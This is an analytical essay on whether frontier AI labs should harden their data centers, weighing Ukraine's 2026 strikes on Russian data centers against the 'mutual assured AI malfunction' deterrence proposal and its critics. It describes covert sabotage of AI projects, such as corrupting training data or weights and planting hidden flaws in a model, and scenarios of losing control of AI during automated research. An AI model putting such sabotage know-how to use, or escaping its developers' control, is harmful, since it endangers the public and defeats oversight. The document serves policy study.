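Ukraine began attacking Russian data centers in October 2026, after recent Russian strikes on data centers in Ukraine had interrupted internet service and television broadcasts. According to Independent en Español's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*, drones struck three sites belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, on October 8, 9 and 11. On October 14 they hit a data center and AI hub belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, and on October 18 they hit a site that serves the social network VKontakte. Ukrainian officials described the campaign as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's internet infrastructure and power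 grid, according to NewsX's *Russians Lose Access to Homes, Bank Accounts, Taxi Bookings and Food Delivery* (2026).

Yandex said it restored most of its main cloud services within days by moving the work to other Russian data centers, according to the Ukrainian magazine Focus (2026). Its AI research may take much longer to recover. The first site hit, in Sasovo, housed two of the company's three supercomputers. They run on American Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia can't easily replace. Most experts expect repairs to take months, if not years, Hürriyet Daily News reports in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026).

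One Russian activist said that Ukraine's strikes on data centers had set Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* more plausibly predicts little effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the leaders.

### What the damage shows

The strikes leave little doubt that data centers are easy to find and cheap to damage. They are huge and can't move, and Iran knew where Stargate UAE was even though its location had been kept out of the news. They also depend on power and cooling equipment that is hard to protect, and a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting harm.

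Backup arrangements failed when an attacker hit several sites. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers, then lost three in four days. AWS had designed its Bahrain region to survive losing one zone, but not two. Companies usually plan for accidents, which seldom disable several buildings at once, but an attacker can choose to hit the backup too.

Ordinary services recovered far faster than specialized computing. Email and payments can run on spare servers in another city, but a supercomputer full of scarce chips has no ready substitute. In this respect, a frontier training run is much more like a supercomputer than like email or payments.

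### Why the strikes don't test the critique of hardening

The attackers cited retaliation and the help that technology companies give to armies. None said it wanted to stop a frontier training run or mentioned being denied access to a model. Iran and Ukraine have no frontier labs whose position they might have wanted to protect. Iran would have had the same reasons to hit Amazon's buildings even if it had already stolen every leading American model.

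The Sasovo strike is the hardest to classify. Ukraine may have wanted to damage Russian AI, since it began its campaign at the site with most of Yandex's supercomputers. But a country under invasion wants to weaken its enemy in any way it can, and nothing suggests that Ukraine would have spared the site if it could have copied Yandex's models.

All these attackers were also already at war. Iran and Ukraine had less retaliation to fear because their enemies were bombing them anyway, whereas a rival attacking in peacetime would be starting a war. Ukraine bombed data centers inside a nuclear-armed state, but it had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years, so its attacks don't show whether leaders would order such an attack on a nuclear power in peacetime.

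The 2026 strikes therefore provide useful evidence about how well bombing works, but little about what would make a rival choose it. They may have made that choice a little easier, because a government that bombs a data center can now point to precedents and can claim that the building served the military. That claim is hard to disprove because commercial sites may hold both military and civilian data.

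### How a frontier lab's position differs

Most American and Chinese data centers are on home soil, which gives them some protection, as the Modern War Institute at West Point notes. Iranian drones could easily reach the Amazon sites in the Gulf, but a rival would have to get weapons across an ocean or smuggle them into the country to hit a site in Indiana. Still, Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) cites experts who think American sites could be vulnerable and say the Pentagon and other security agencies have little spare capacity to replace what they lose, particularly in wartime.

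The United States has far more data centers than Yandex, with nearly 3,000 new ones planned or under construction in late 2025. Few of them could host a frontier training run. Help Net Security describes a study that covers eleven frontier AI data centers across the United States and China. Anthropic's site in Indiana has the equivalent of about 471,000 high-end processors, and older buildings would have to be rebuilt to run such equipment.

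A strike would be unlikely to destroy the model if the lab kept a recent copy of the weights elsewhere. Amazon permanently lost customers' data only where no copy existed outside the damaged zones. The lab would lose computing power, so its delay would depend on whether it had another suitable site. It might be able to switch chips from serving customers to training, if they were in large enough clusters.

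A project is much harder to stop if the lab can run it from several sites. Suppose a strike has an 80% chance of disabling any one site, and the lab can continue as long as one survives. The attacker's chance of stopping the project is then 80% if the lab has one site, about 51% if it has three, and about 33% if it has five. These figures assume that each strike succeeds or fails independently. If the sites share a weakness, such as thin air defenses, spreading the work helps less. Even an attack that left one site standing could slow the project badly.

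Spreading the work out also conflicts with protecting it from theft. Each site that can take over the training needs a copy of the weights, and each copy is another target for thieves. An encrypted backup with the key stored elsewhere would reduce the problem, but a site that runs the model has to be able to decrypt it. A lab could avoid this by moving everything to one very secure site, but Katzke and Futerman warn that a single attack could then do more damage. Consolidating this way could raise the risk of attack by giving the rival a better target, even if it did nothing to frighten the rival.

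### Bunkers, air defenses and their limits

A lab or its government can respond by physically hardening data centers. For its AI campus, the UAE is considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, drone and missile interceptors, and jamming equipment. Officials may put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Companies in the United States, China and Europe have already built data centers in old mines and bunkers, but a gigawatt campus would be a much larger project. Reuters could not determine how much the UAE's changes would add to the cost or construction time.

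Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such measures are costly and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by swarms of cheap drones. They may also fail to protect the power supply. Burying the chips doesn't remove this weakness. An attacker could still target power lines on the surface, or the cooling equipment there, which is needed because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat that has to leave the site. Goldman quotes an insurance executive who thinks little can be done to harden these buildings against bombs.

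Physical hardening would still help if it forced an attacker to use more and bigger weapons or to hit the power grid as well, since a larger attack invites more retaliation. But digging a bunker takes years, and a rival could watch much of the work by satellite, so it might attack before the bunker was finished.

Existing physical security standards mostly cover break-ins and unauthorized access, not attacks from the air, according to Mint (2026). A lab could therefore meet strict rules for protecting its model weights while its electrical transformers stood in the open behind a fence.

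### Campuses built abroad

Cheap energy, subsidies and faster permits give American companies reasons to build overseas. President Trump announced agreements in May 2025 to build frontier AI data centers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Brookings lists several dangers besides bombing. Spies might steal weights or chips, the host government might use its own laws to demand data or changes to operations, and the United States might come to depend on facilities the host could use as leverage.

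An agreement with the host can address some of these dangers, but it can't guarantee that a third country won't attack. Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. That location could make the campus a target even in a war unrelated to AI.

A rival may also lose less by attacking a site abroad, because it would not be bombing the United States itself. In the earlier model's invented numbers, hardening raised the value of a strike from 4 to 9.25. That is still less than the 30 the rival would lose by attacking American soil, but more than the 8 it would lose by striking a Gulf campus, so hardening would tip it into striking the campus. An American promise to defend the campus could raise that loss, but would also commit the United States to fight over the campus.

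The strike would be worth that much only if it stopped the project, and it wouldn't if the lab could finish the training at home. It therefore matters a great deal whether the campus trains models or answers users' questions. Brookings points out that a data center answering questions works better close to its users, whereas a training run can take place almost anywhere. A company could serve its Gulf customers from Abu Dhabi and train its next model in the United States. Bombing the Abu Dhabi campus would then hurt its business but do little to slow the next model.

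## What is deterrence by mutual sabotage, and what does it ask of lab security?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect rivals to sabotage its project before it is finished. They expect great powers to try to stop a rival that comes close enough to dominance, and they want to make that danger a source of stability. No government that bombed data centers in 2026 said it was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. The threat of sabotage works only if projects stay open to it, so MAIM requires that labs not be so secure that rivals can't sabotage them.

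### Why a rival would not wait

MAIM is motivated by fear of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work. Hendrycks and colleagues think a rival's superintelligence could threaten a state's survival in two ways. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it, which would endanger every country, including the rival itself.

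The first danger comes from weapons research. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could keep inventing new weapons faster than others could respond, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. They say Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use such a system peacefully, which is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem.

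They expect the decisive lead to come from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Research at machine speed could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They also think developers are most likely to lose control during the recursion, because people would supervise very little of the work.

A stolen copy does nothing to reduce the second danger, that of an uncontrollable AI. A government that fears American dominance might feel safer with its own copy of the American AI, but one that fears losing control of AI would still want the American project stopped. Suppose, in the earlier model of the rival's choice, that half of the feared loss comes from this second danger. Striking is then worth 7 to the rival when theft is easy and about 9.6 after hardening. A rival that would lose 6 by striking would attack in both cases,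 so hardening no longer changes its decision.

### Stopping a project instead of punishing an attack

The name imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which a nuclear power refrains from attacking because the victim would destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a rival instead acts before the leader's AI project is finished, and the leader loses the project. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They call such action preemption, but in this report's terms it is prevention.

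They argue that the threat doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because it is not a threat of retaliation. A developer that expects somebody to ruin its training run has less reason to start it, even if it could never prove who was responsible.

MAD and MAIM also depend on different vulnerabilities. Under MAD, each side's cities are exposed, but protecting its weapons in hardened silos and submarines made deterrence steadier, because a country that can't lose its weapons in a surprise attack doesn't have to fire them early. Under MAIM, the AI project itself must be exposed, so protecting it would weaken deterrence.

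The threat brings stability only if the state making it also restrains itself, because a state that sabotaged others while racing ahead would be trying to win. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an American research nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, describes the proposal as limiting AI development at home while using the threat of sabotage to make rivals do the same.

### Up the escalation ladder

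Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks on an AI project as a ladder, from quiet spying to wider conflict. The last column below is a rough judgment of how much strong security against theft would hinder each step.

| Step | What the rival does | Effect of strong theft defenses |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Finds out what a project is doing and what it depends on | Large if the lab isolates its research, small if it only prevents copying |
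| Covert sabotage | Uses insiders or hackers to corrupt data, weights or chip production, or to make training quietly go badly; steals weights | Large if the defenses also prevent tampering |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling systems or nearby power plants | Small |
| Physical attack | Strikes data centers | None |
| Wider hostilities | Threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI | None |

The steps are meant to give both sides time to stop. By starting with limited sabotage, a rival could show that it objects to a project and is prepared to go further. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and they say they are not advocating attacks.

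Stealing weights leaves the leader's project running, but its place on the ladder makes sense if theft counts as sabotage because it narrows the gap with the leader, as a commenter defending MAIM argues under Wildeford and Delaney's essay. In this scheme, theft is one of the mildest hostile acts a frightened rival can choose.

The ladder makes the critique of hardening more specific. If a lab prevents both copying and tampering, a rival's next available step is an open cyberattack, though the rival might find that too risky.

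### Secure against terrorists, open to superpowers

A large part of the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues propose is keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states. They object only to security meant to stop superpowers, because they consider it implausible and provocative.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe nearly the same arrangement under the name "Threat of Sabotage". They state the security requirement more exactly, saying that a project must be secure enough to keep its model from spreading to non-state groups, but open enough for rival countries to see its progress and interfere with it. They list the right level of security as an unanswered question.

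On RAND's scale, this would put a lab somewhere above SL3 and below SL5. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025), a review of the arguments about MAIM, Delaney suggests not pursuing SL5, but only for people who prefer MAIM to an American race. His reasoning is that weaker security would give rivals a better view of the project and make their cyberattacks more effective, so they would be less likely to resort to missiles.

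The range between too little security and too much may be narrow, and it may disappear if AI makes criminal gangs more capable, as Nevo expects. A lab also can't easily choose which states get in, because a weakness left for China could serve Russia or North Korea, whose leaders might have different reasons for using it. Barnett and Scher ask how a project could be exposed to sabotage by "the right actors", but they don't claim to have an answer.

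### What the missile-defense treaty can justify

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. Each superpower had reason to worry about the other's missile defenses, because a country that could stop its rival's missiles could attack without fearing retaliation. In the treaty, they agreed to limit those defenses and remain vulnerable to each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding about fortifying data centers. They think a bunker for a frontier training run would be expensive and unwise, and that even rumors of one could alarm a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja add that present data centers are too large and give off too much heat to bury easily, and that a state trying to protect them would fall behind in the meantime. The comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay suggests that a state could threaten to sabotage any large underground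 data center while its rival was still building it.

The analogy fits physical hardening much better than it fits protecting the weights. The treaty restricted defenses against attack, but it let both superpowers keep their warhead designs secret, and that secrecy did not weaken deterrence. By the same reasoning, a lab could guard its weights closely and still leave its buildings, power lines and training runs open to disruption.

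Some defenses against theft also keep out saboteurs or hide a lab's progress. The comment lists "heavily securitized projects that are harder to surveil or steal weights from" among the developments that would weaken mutual vulnerability, along with fortified buildings and training that needs less concentrated computing power. It treats being hard to watch and being hard to steal from as one change, but limits on outgoing data make weights harder to steal without making a lab harder to watch.

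MAIM itself needs rivals to be able to see a project and disable it, but not to steal the model.

### Keeping the threat credible and limited

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that states will have to maintain mutual vulnerability, and they propose several ways to do so, starting with clear red lines. States should make known what they would sabotage and how they might escalate, so that no one mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. The main red line in the proposal is an intelligence recursion, which Hendrycks and Khoja describe as a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves. They accept that governments would have to refine this line through continuing talks.

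States should also improve their means of cyber sabotage, so that a frightened government has something to use before missiles. Building data centers far from cities would also help, because a strike on a remote site would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a wider war. Rivals should use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, so that they can tell a destabilizing project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

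Timing remains a difficulty even with these measures. Barnett and Scher argue that the arrangement is stable only if states can detect a dangerous project and stop it within its "breakout time", the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI. If a country can break out in three months, a rival that needs four to notice and respond is too slow to deter it. A long training run on thousands of chips gives the rival some warning and a target, but a small amount of further training on an existing model may give it neither.

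Barnett and Scher suggest ways to lengthen breakout times, such as dismantling data centers and deleting the most capable models, though they concede that a rival would struggle to verify a deletion. They also consider a ban on putting data centers in bunkers or submarines. Sabotage might also become less effective with repetition, since each attack reveals a weakness that the victim can repair.

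Supporters of MAIM have a reason to worry about theft because it can shorten breakout time. A state that steals a model able to automate AI research is much closer to the red line than before, and may need few chips to cross it. Even if the theft reassures that state, it can leave everyone else with less time to react.

A later proposal shows that an AI project can be easy to disable without being easy to steal from. *AI 2040*, a plan from the group behind *AI 2027*, relies on "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". As Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026) describes it, the United States would put nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and the chips there would need encrypted messages from China to keep running. China could halt American AI by withholding the messages, without needing access to the weights. This would require far more cooperation than MAIM, which its supporters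 say could begin without a treaty.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM the default because sabotage is already relatively easy and great powers have reason to use it against a bid for dominance. They also recommend preserving MAIM. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper did not make clear whether it was describing MAIM or recommending it, and the comment under their essay concedes that the paper could have been clearer. The distinction matters because states might fall into mutual sabotage that nobody should want, or fail to adopt a version that would have made them safer.

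Delaney later estimated how likely this forecast was, with China as the saboteur. He gave a 70% chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then act, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that such threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months. The figures are his personal judgments, and each step faces many objections, including unclear red lines and fear of retaliation.

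The recommendation depends on how deterrence compares with the alternatives, and people who agree on the forecast can still disagree about what to recommend. Delaney points to how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help in making AI safe, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as equally high under Threat of Sabotage and under an American national project to win the race. They expect less danger of losing control of AI under Threat of Sabotage, because development would be slower, but they prefer an international halt to either. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary and hope it will hold until relations improve enough for states to develop superintelligence slowly, under joint supervision.

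Advice to stop short of SL5 for the sake of MAIM depends on both claims. If China would sabotage a bid for dominance, keeping American labs within reach of its hackers might spare the labs' data centers from missiles. If it would not, the labs would have given up their best protection against theft without gaining any deterrence.

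## Would threats of sabotage deter anyone?

Leaving labs open to a superpower's saboteurs makes sense only if the threat of sabotage restrains the leader, and critics of MAIM doubt that it would. David Abecassis of MIRI tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: the leader can't do what the rival fears without crossing it, the rival can see when the leader crosses it, and both know where it is. The rival must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the leader hopes to gain, and the leader must take such harm into account when deciding what to do. Abecassis finds MAIM weak on most of these conditions.

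### No obvious red line

AI improves a little at a time, unlike a nuclear launch, which is a single, unmistakable event. Wildeford and Delaney therefore expect "salami slicing", in which the leader advances in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. Supporters of MAIM reply that fully automated AI research would stand out from the earlier steps.

Abecassis doubts it would, because each new model speeds up researchers a bit more than the last. He also thinks a line drawn there comes about as late as possible. Very little time may separate AI that writes software from AI that designs a weapon able to disable a nuclear arsenal. Drawing the line earlier, at models that can automate research, has different problems. A lab can approach that line without trying to, since a model that programs better is also more useful for AI research. Developers can't reliably predict how good their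 next model will be at a given task, and they can improve a finished model with further training or better software around it. A foreign government would have to judge all this from outside, and Arnold doubts it could see enough to do so.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Courts likewise apply words such as "reasonable" without defining them exactly. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" wouldn't work, but they expect talks to make the thresholds clearer. If talks fail, early sabotage would show the leader that it had gone too far.

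Ambiguous threats deter attacks on a power grid better than they deter AI development. A government that blacks out its rival's cities knows it is doing something hostile, even if it can't predict the response, while a lab that trains a somewhat better model is just continuing its usual work. The best covert sabotage also looks like a bug, and sabotage is a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for an accident.

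Inspections could make the line easier to see, and MAIM's supporters want states to obtain them by threatening sabotage. Abecassis finds this circular, because without inspections a rival can't detect violations and so can't credibly threaten to punish them. The rival could instead threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but the leader would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

### Would a rival risk retaliation?

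A threat to attack a nuclear power's data centers may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney point out that, under its 2018 nuclear strategy, the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. A missile attack would be even more dangerous, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that China seems unable to launch a long-range missile strike that the United States would recognize as non-nuclear. Washington might therefore mistake an attack on a data center for the start of a nuclear war.

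RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a more practical objection to MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argued that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, a point Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. This overstates how hard it would be to stop a single training run, because few of those sites could host one. The objection is stronger if the leading country can move the work, since the attacker would then have to disable every site where it might continue.

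Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes toward sabotage to change. They argue that bombing a data center seems outrageous today because governments don't yet regard building superintelligence as a hostile act, but that mutual assured destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Rehman and colleagues had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for AI dominance, and that sabotaging such a bid would be self-defense. They also say that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake.

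That last point is convincing for hacking but hardly applies to missiles, which no government fires routinely. A commenter on Delaney's review puts the chance that China would use milder sabotage at about 95% and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%. These figures are guesses, but the large gap between them is plausible, and it means that much of MAIM's credibility comes from the kinds of attack that good security would stop.

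### When sabotage only causes delay

Even a successful attack might not end a project. Wildeford and Delaney note that the leader could rebuild a damaged data center, move the training elsewhere or spread it across many sites. In tabletop exercises about superintelligence that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. He has not yet seen hacking or even physical strikes halt AI development in such a game, though he says he has seen only a few.

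MAIM is supposed to work by denial, which means convincing the leading state that its project will fail. If sabotage only delays the project, the rival would probably also have to threaten punishment by attacking targets other than AI. Abecassis considers punishment much more likely to escalate.

Rehman and colleagues think that even a fully credible threat might not deter a leader. A leader loses its project if it halts, and also if it carries on and is attacked, so it has little to lose by carrying on.

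But a leading state that continues may spend billions and end up in a war, whereas halting early would save the money and let it ask its rival to halt too. Abecassis acknowledges that governments are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing a huge investment could deter some from a gamble that looks good on average. He also expects fear of a rival's superintelligence to make others bolder.

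According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM would help even against a leader determined to build superintelligence at any cost. If rivals threaten only the riskiest methods, the leader has a reason to choose safer ones. Protecting its project would also use up resources that could have gone to research. Hendrycks and Khoja also think powerful states could block the supply chains for advanced chips for months or years. Delaney suggests that China could plant a hidden flaw in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, leaving the United States unable to trust the model for military work.

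Some of these benefits come from carrying out sabotage rather than threatening it. They may be worth having, but a government that sabotages its rival every few months to slow it down has not deterred that rival.

### Hurrying and hiding

A country that is ahead can respond to threats of sabotage by trying to build superintelligence before anyone stops it. Mazarr argues that a country that succeeded before an attack could then prevent the attack. If so, the threat gives the leading country a reason to rush through the stage when it is vulnerable, which is also when supporters of MAIM most want it to be careful.

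The leader gains more from rushing if automated research produces superintelligence quickly. If that takes a year, rushing might save a few weeks and still leave the rival plenty of time to act. If it takes only a month, saving those weeks could leave the rival too little time.

The leader could also eventually hide its project. Today's frontier data centers are too large to hide, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power a given model needs. The reader who commented on Delaney's review calculates that, if efficiency triples every year, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in five years. A government could carry out a run of that size at a secret site. The reader expects China to respond by giving up on sabotage, speeding up its own project and relying partly on theft to keep up.

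Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries the dangers of hurrying and hiding. This is fair for hurrying, since a leader that fears losing the race would hurry even without threats of sabotage, but it is less convincing for hiding, because a leader that expects an attack has more reason to hide.

### If only missiles are left

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make the objection most relevant to hardening in *Against racing to AGI*. They expect governments to guard important AI projects much better than labs guard their models today. A project might use so many AI systems to fix bugs that even state hackers who made it their top priority would struggle to get in, while better surveillance could catch human saboteurs. Deterrence would then depend on missiles alone, an arrangement they consider dangerously unstable. For example, a government might wrongly believe that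 its rival was training the most advanced AI so far in a particular data center, perhaps because the rival had begun to hide its work, and risk nuclear war by firing on the site.

Deterrence could become unstable even without perfect security, if just one frightened state couldn't hack into the labs or could do only minor damage once inside. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have seldom had severe, targeted effects, even in wars involving leading cyber powers.

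Their argument needs one more step, because a state that loses its milder options could give up instead of escalating. Suppose a lab has stopped most theft. With the same invented numbers as before, the rival's expected loss from waiting is 18.5 if it sees a 20% chance that the project will bring a decisive advantage, and 46.25 if it sees a 50% chance. The table extends the earlier model of the rival's choice to several kinds of attack and shows the rival's net gain from each.

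| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Cost to the rival | Net gain if the rival sees a 20% chance | Net gain if it sees a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 3 | 6.3 | 20.1 |
| Open cyberattack | 0.4 | 6 | 1.4 | 12.5 |
| Missile strike | 0.8 | 30 | −15.2 | 7 |

The rival prefers covert sabotage in both cases. If the lab keeps saboteurs out, the rival turns to an open cyberattack, perhaps on the power supply. If the defenders block the cyberattack too, the rival gives up if it sees a 20% chance and launches missiles if it sees a 50% chance.

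Blocking the milder attacks removes options that a very frightened rival would have chosen before missiles, but it doesn't make missiles more attractive. With these numbers, a missile strike beats doing nothing only if the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage above about 41%.

The option of theft raises this threshold sharply. If the rival still had an 80% chance of stealing a copy that would spare it three quarters of the loss, it would have to be about 94% sure of a decisive advantage before a missile strike became worthwhile. The critique of hardening is therefore strongest when a rival is extremely frightened, a stolen copy would bring it close to parity, and it has no milder attack left.

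A less frightened rival has more reason to race to build AI than to attack. The reader who commented on Delaney's review thinks hardening could make sabotage ineffective, for instance if AI agents tested all of a lab's software and replaced the employees whom spies recruit. In that reader's view, China might then be reluctant to escalate and would try to keep up by accelerating its own project. This would avoid war for now, but it would give both countries less time to make their AI safe.

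The table also leaves out the leader's reaction, which makes the missile problem worse. A leader that thinks its rival has only missiles, and won't dare use them, has little reason to slow down. As the leader carries on, the rival's estimate may rise from 20% to 50%, turning an empty threat into a real one without warning to either government. Milder sabotage could have warned them, at least if the leader recognized it as sabotage.

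Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't conclude that states should reject deterrence. They say a race could also lead to nuclear escalation, and they can't determine whether a race or deterrence would be more dangerous. They think deterrence deserves particular attention if a catastrophe or a decisive advantage seems imminent and nobody has a better way to prevent it. Even then, they expect deterrence only to delay progress, because it can't stop chips and algorithms from improving.

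### Harden, hide and threaten retaliation

The United States could also reject mutual vulnerability. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the US hardens its AI projects, promises massive retaliation for any attack on them, and makes it hard for China to tell how advanced they are or where to strike. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than practicing MAIM without agreement on red lines, and say it keeps a decisive American victory possible.

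Two parts of this strategy directly address the missile problem. Hardening can make a strike less likely to stop the project, and the promise of retaliation gives a rival more to lose by trying. In the table, raising the cost of a missile strike from 30 to 40 would deter even the more frightened rival.

Hiding the project can have the opposite effect. A rival that can't see how far the leader has got may assume the worst, and one that puts the chance of a decisive advantage at 60% would launch even if doing so meant a loss of 40. A threat of massive retaliation is also hard to make credible, because China may doubt that the United States would start a war over a slow training run that might just have a bug. If the United States did blame China for a real accident, its promise to retaliate would push it toward war over sabotage that never happened.

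For people who would rather see the United States race than accept MAIM, Delaney recommends combining hardening and threats of retaliation with measures to convince China that the United States doesn't plan to crush it. This is more promising than hiding, but China would have to stay convinced during a race whose purpose might be dominance.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that an opaque, heavily hardened race would invite panic, though much of that danger comes from the secrecy.

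### What the critics would do instead

Mazarr proposes a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would watch Chinese progress as closely as possible and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. Most importantly, it would make its AI industry and the rest of society harder to harm, partly by hiding, dispersing and physically hardening AI infrastructure.

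Mazarr thinks MAIM misunderstands the Cold War, when peace depended on secure retaliation rather than constant threats to strike first. He and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither country could easily tell when the other was close to superintelligence.

His alternative relies on his expectation that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so that no single moment lets one country dominate. In biology, for example, discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still have to make the resulting products. He sees no sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden, decisive shift. But he concedes that this could change if a single threshold came into view, and that leaders' perceptions matter at least as much as the facts. His plan also conflicts with itself, because each country would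 want to see as much as possible of the other's AI while hiding parts of its own.

In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a related plan that focuses on surviving a rival's advances. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, instead of firing as soon as a warning arrives. Frelinger and Mueller want to make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military forces. Their priority is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

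In the model, a country that could withstand a rival's AI expects to lose less from falling behind, so it has less reason to attack. Such defenses would make the United States less worried about Chinese progress, but China would worry less about American progress only if it could build similar defenses, and an American effort to counter Chinese forces might make that harder.

The RAND plans treat resilience as stabilizing, while Hendrycks and colleagues advise against fortifying AI projects. The disagreement comes from different expectations about AI progress. Strong protection gives a project's owner time to wait out a crisis if progress is gradual, but it looks like preparation for a takeover if one project could suddenly leave its rivals helpless.

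MIRI's researchers also fear a sudden shift but want to stop much earlier. Abecassis would draw red lines around making advanced chips, or around gathering enough of them in data centers to train frontier models, because rivals can monitor these activities more easily than research. This would delay some benefits of advanced AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while preserving access to today's safe uses of AI. If the treaty held, it would remove the project that the rival fears, so governments would not have to decide how exposed that project should be.

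### Why a weak threat can still end in an attack

The critique of hardening could be right even if MAIM fails. MAIM works only if threats of sabotage make the leader stop. If the threats fail, a rival government may still attack, which is the outcome the critique warns about.

If threats of sabotage don't deter the leading country, the effect of hardening depends on why they fail. If rivals are too afraid of retaliation to attack, or don't believe that AI could bring a decisive advantage, hardening won't provoke them. But if the leading country thinks its rival is bluffing, or expects sabotage to cause only a delay, it will continue developing AI. The rival may then attack anyway, because a delay of six months could let a country that far behind catch up.

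Delaney's estimates give about a 25% chance that China acts and the United States backs down. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States doesn't back down. The second figure is as uncertain as the first, partly because China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight back.

Delaney's 17% covers everything from hacking to nuclear strikes, and China would most likely choose hacking, which good security can prevent. Hardening would therefore not add 17% to the risk of attack. It adds to the danger only if it leads a rival to choose an attack that the lab's security can't stop, and the rival is frightened enough to accept the retaliation.

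If MAIM fails as a deterrent, leaving labs open to Chinese hackers loses its main benefit, because the hackers' access would no longer restrain the United States. The remaining argument is that a rival able to steal or quietly sabotage a model might not fire missiles. That would justify weaker security only if leaders were seriously likely to order a missile strike.

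## How likely are leaders to choose a preventive attack over AI?

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to avoid falling behind. Estimates of how likely such an attack is rest on theory, on games in which people play national leaders, and on what actual leaders say about AI. In the main theoretical study, Burdette and Demelash at RAND judge that the probability of war over AGI is low in absolute terms.

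### The RAND study of preventive attack

Burdette and Demelash start from the general theory of preventive war. Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes in the newsletter *Import AI 430*. The last column of the table below is a rough judgment of how theft defenses affect each one.

| Variable | What pushes leaders toward attack | Effect of theft defenses |
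|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | They expect it to be large, fast and lasting | Make the leader's advantage last longer |
| How well an attack would work | The project depends on a few vulnerable sites | Block some covert sabotage but no missiles |
| What an attack would cost | They think they can avoid a general war | May leave only open attacks, which cost more |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | They expect the rival to attack or make extreme demands once it is stronger | May look hostile if they also hide the project |

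The study finds that an attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. If AI instead spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark sees a dilemma, because explaining to officials how powerful AI could become may make them more willing to attack.

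Theft defenses mainly affect how long the advantage lasts, so they strengthen one of the beliefs the study considers dangerous but do little to strengthen the others.

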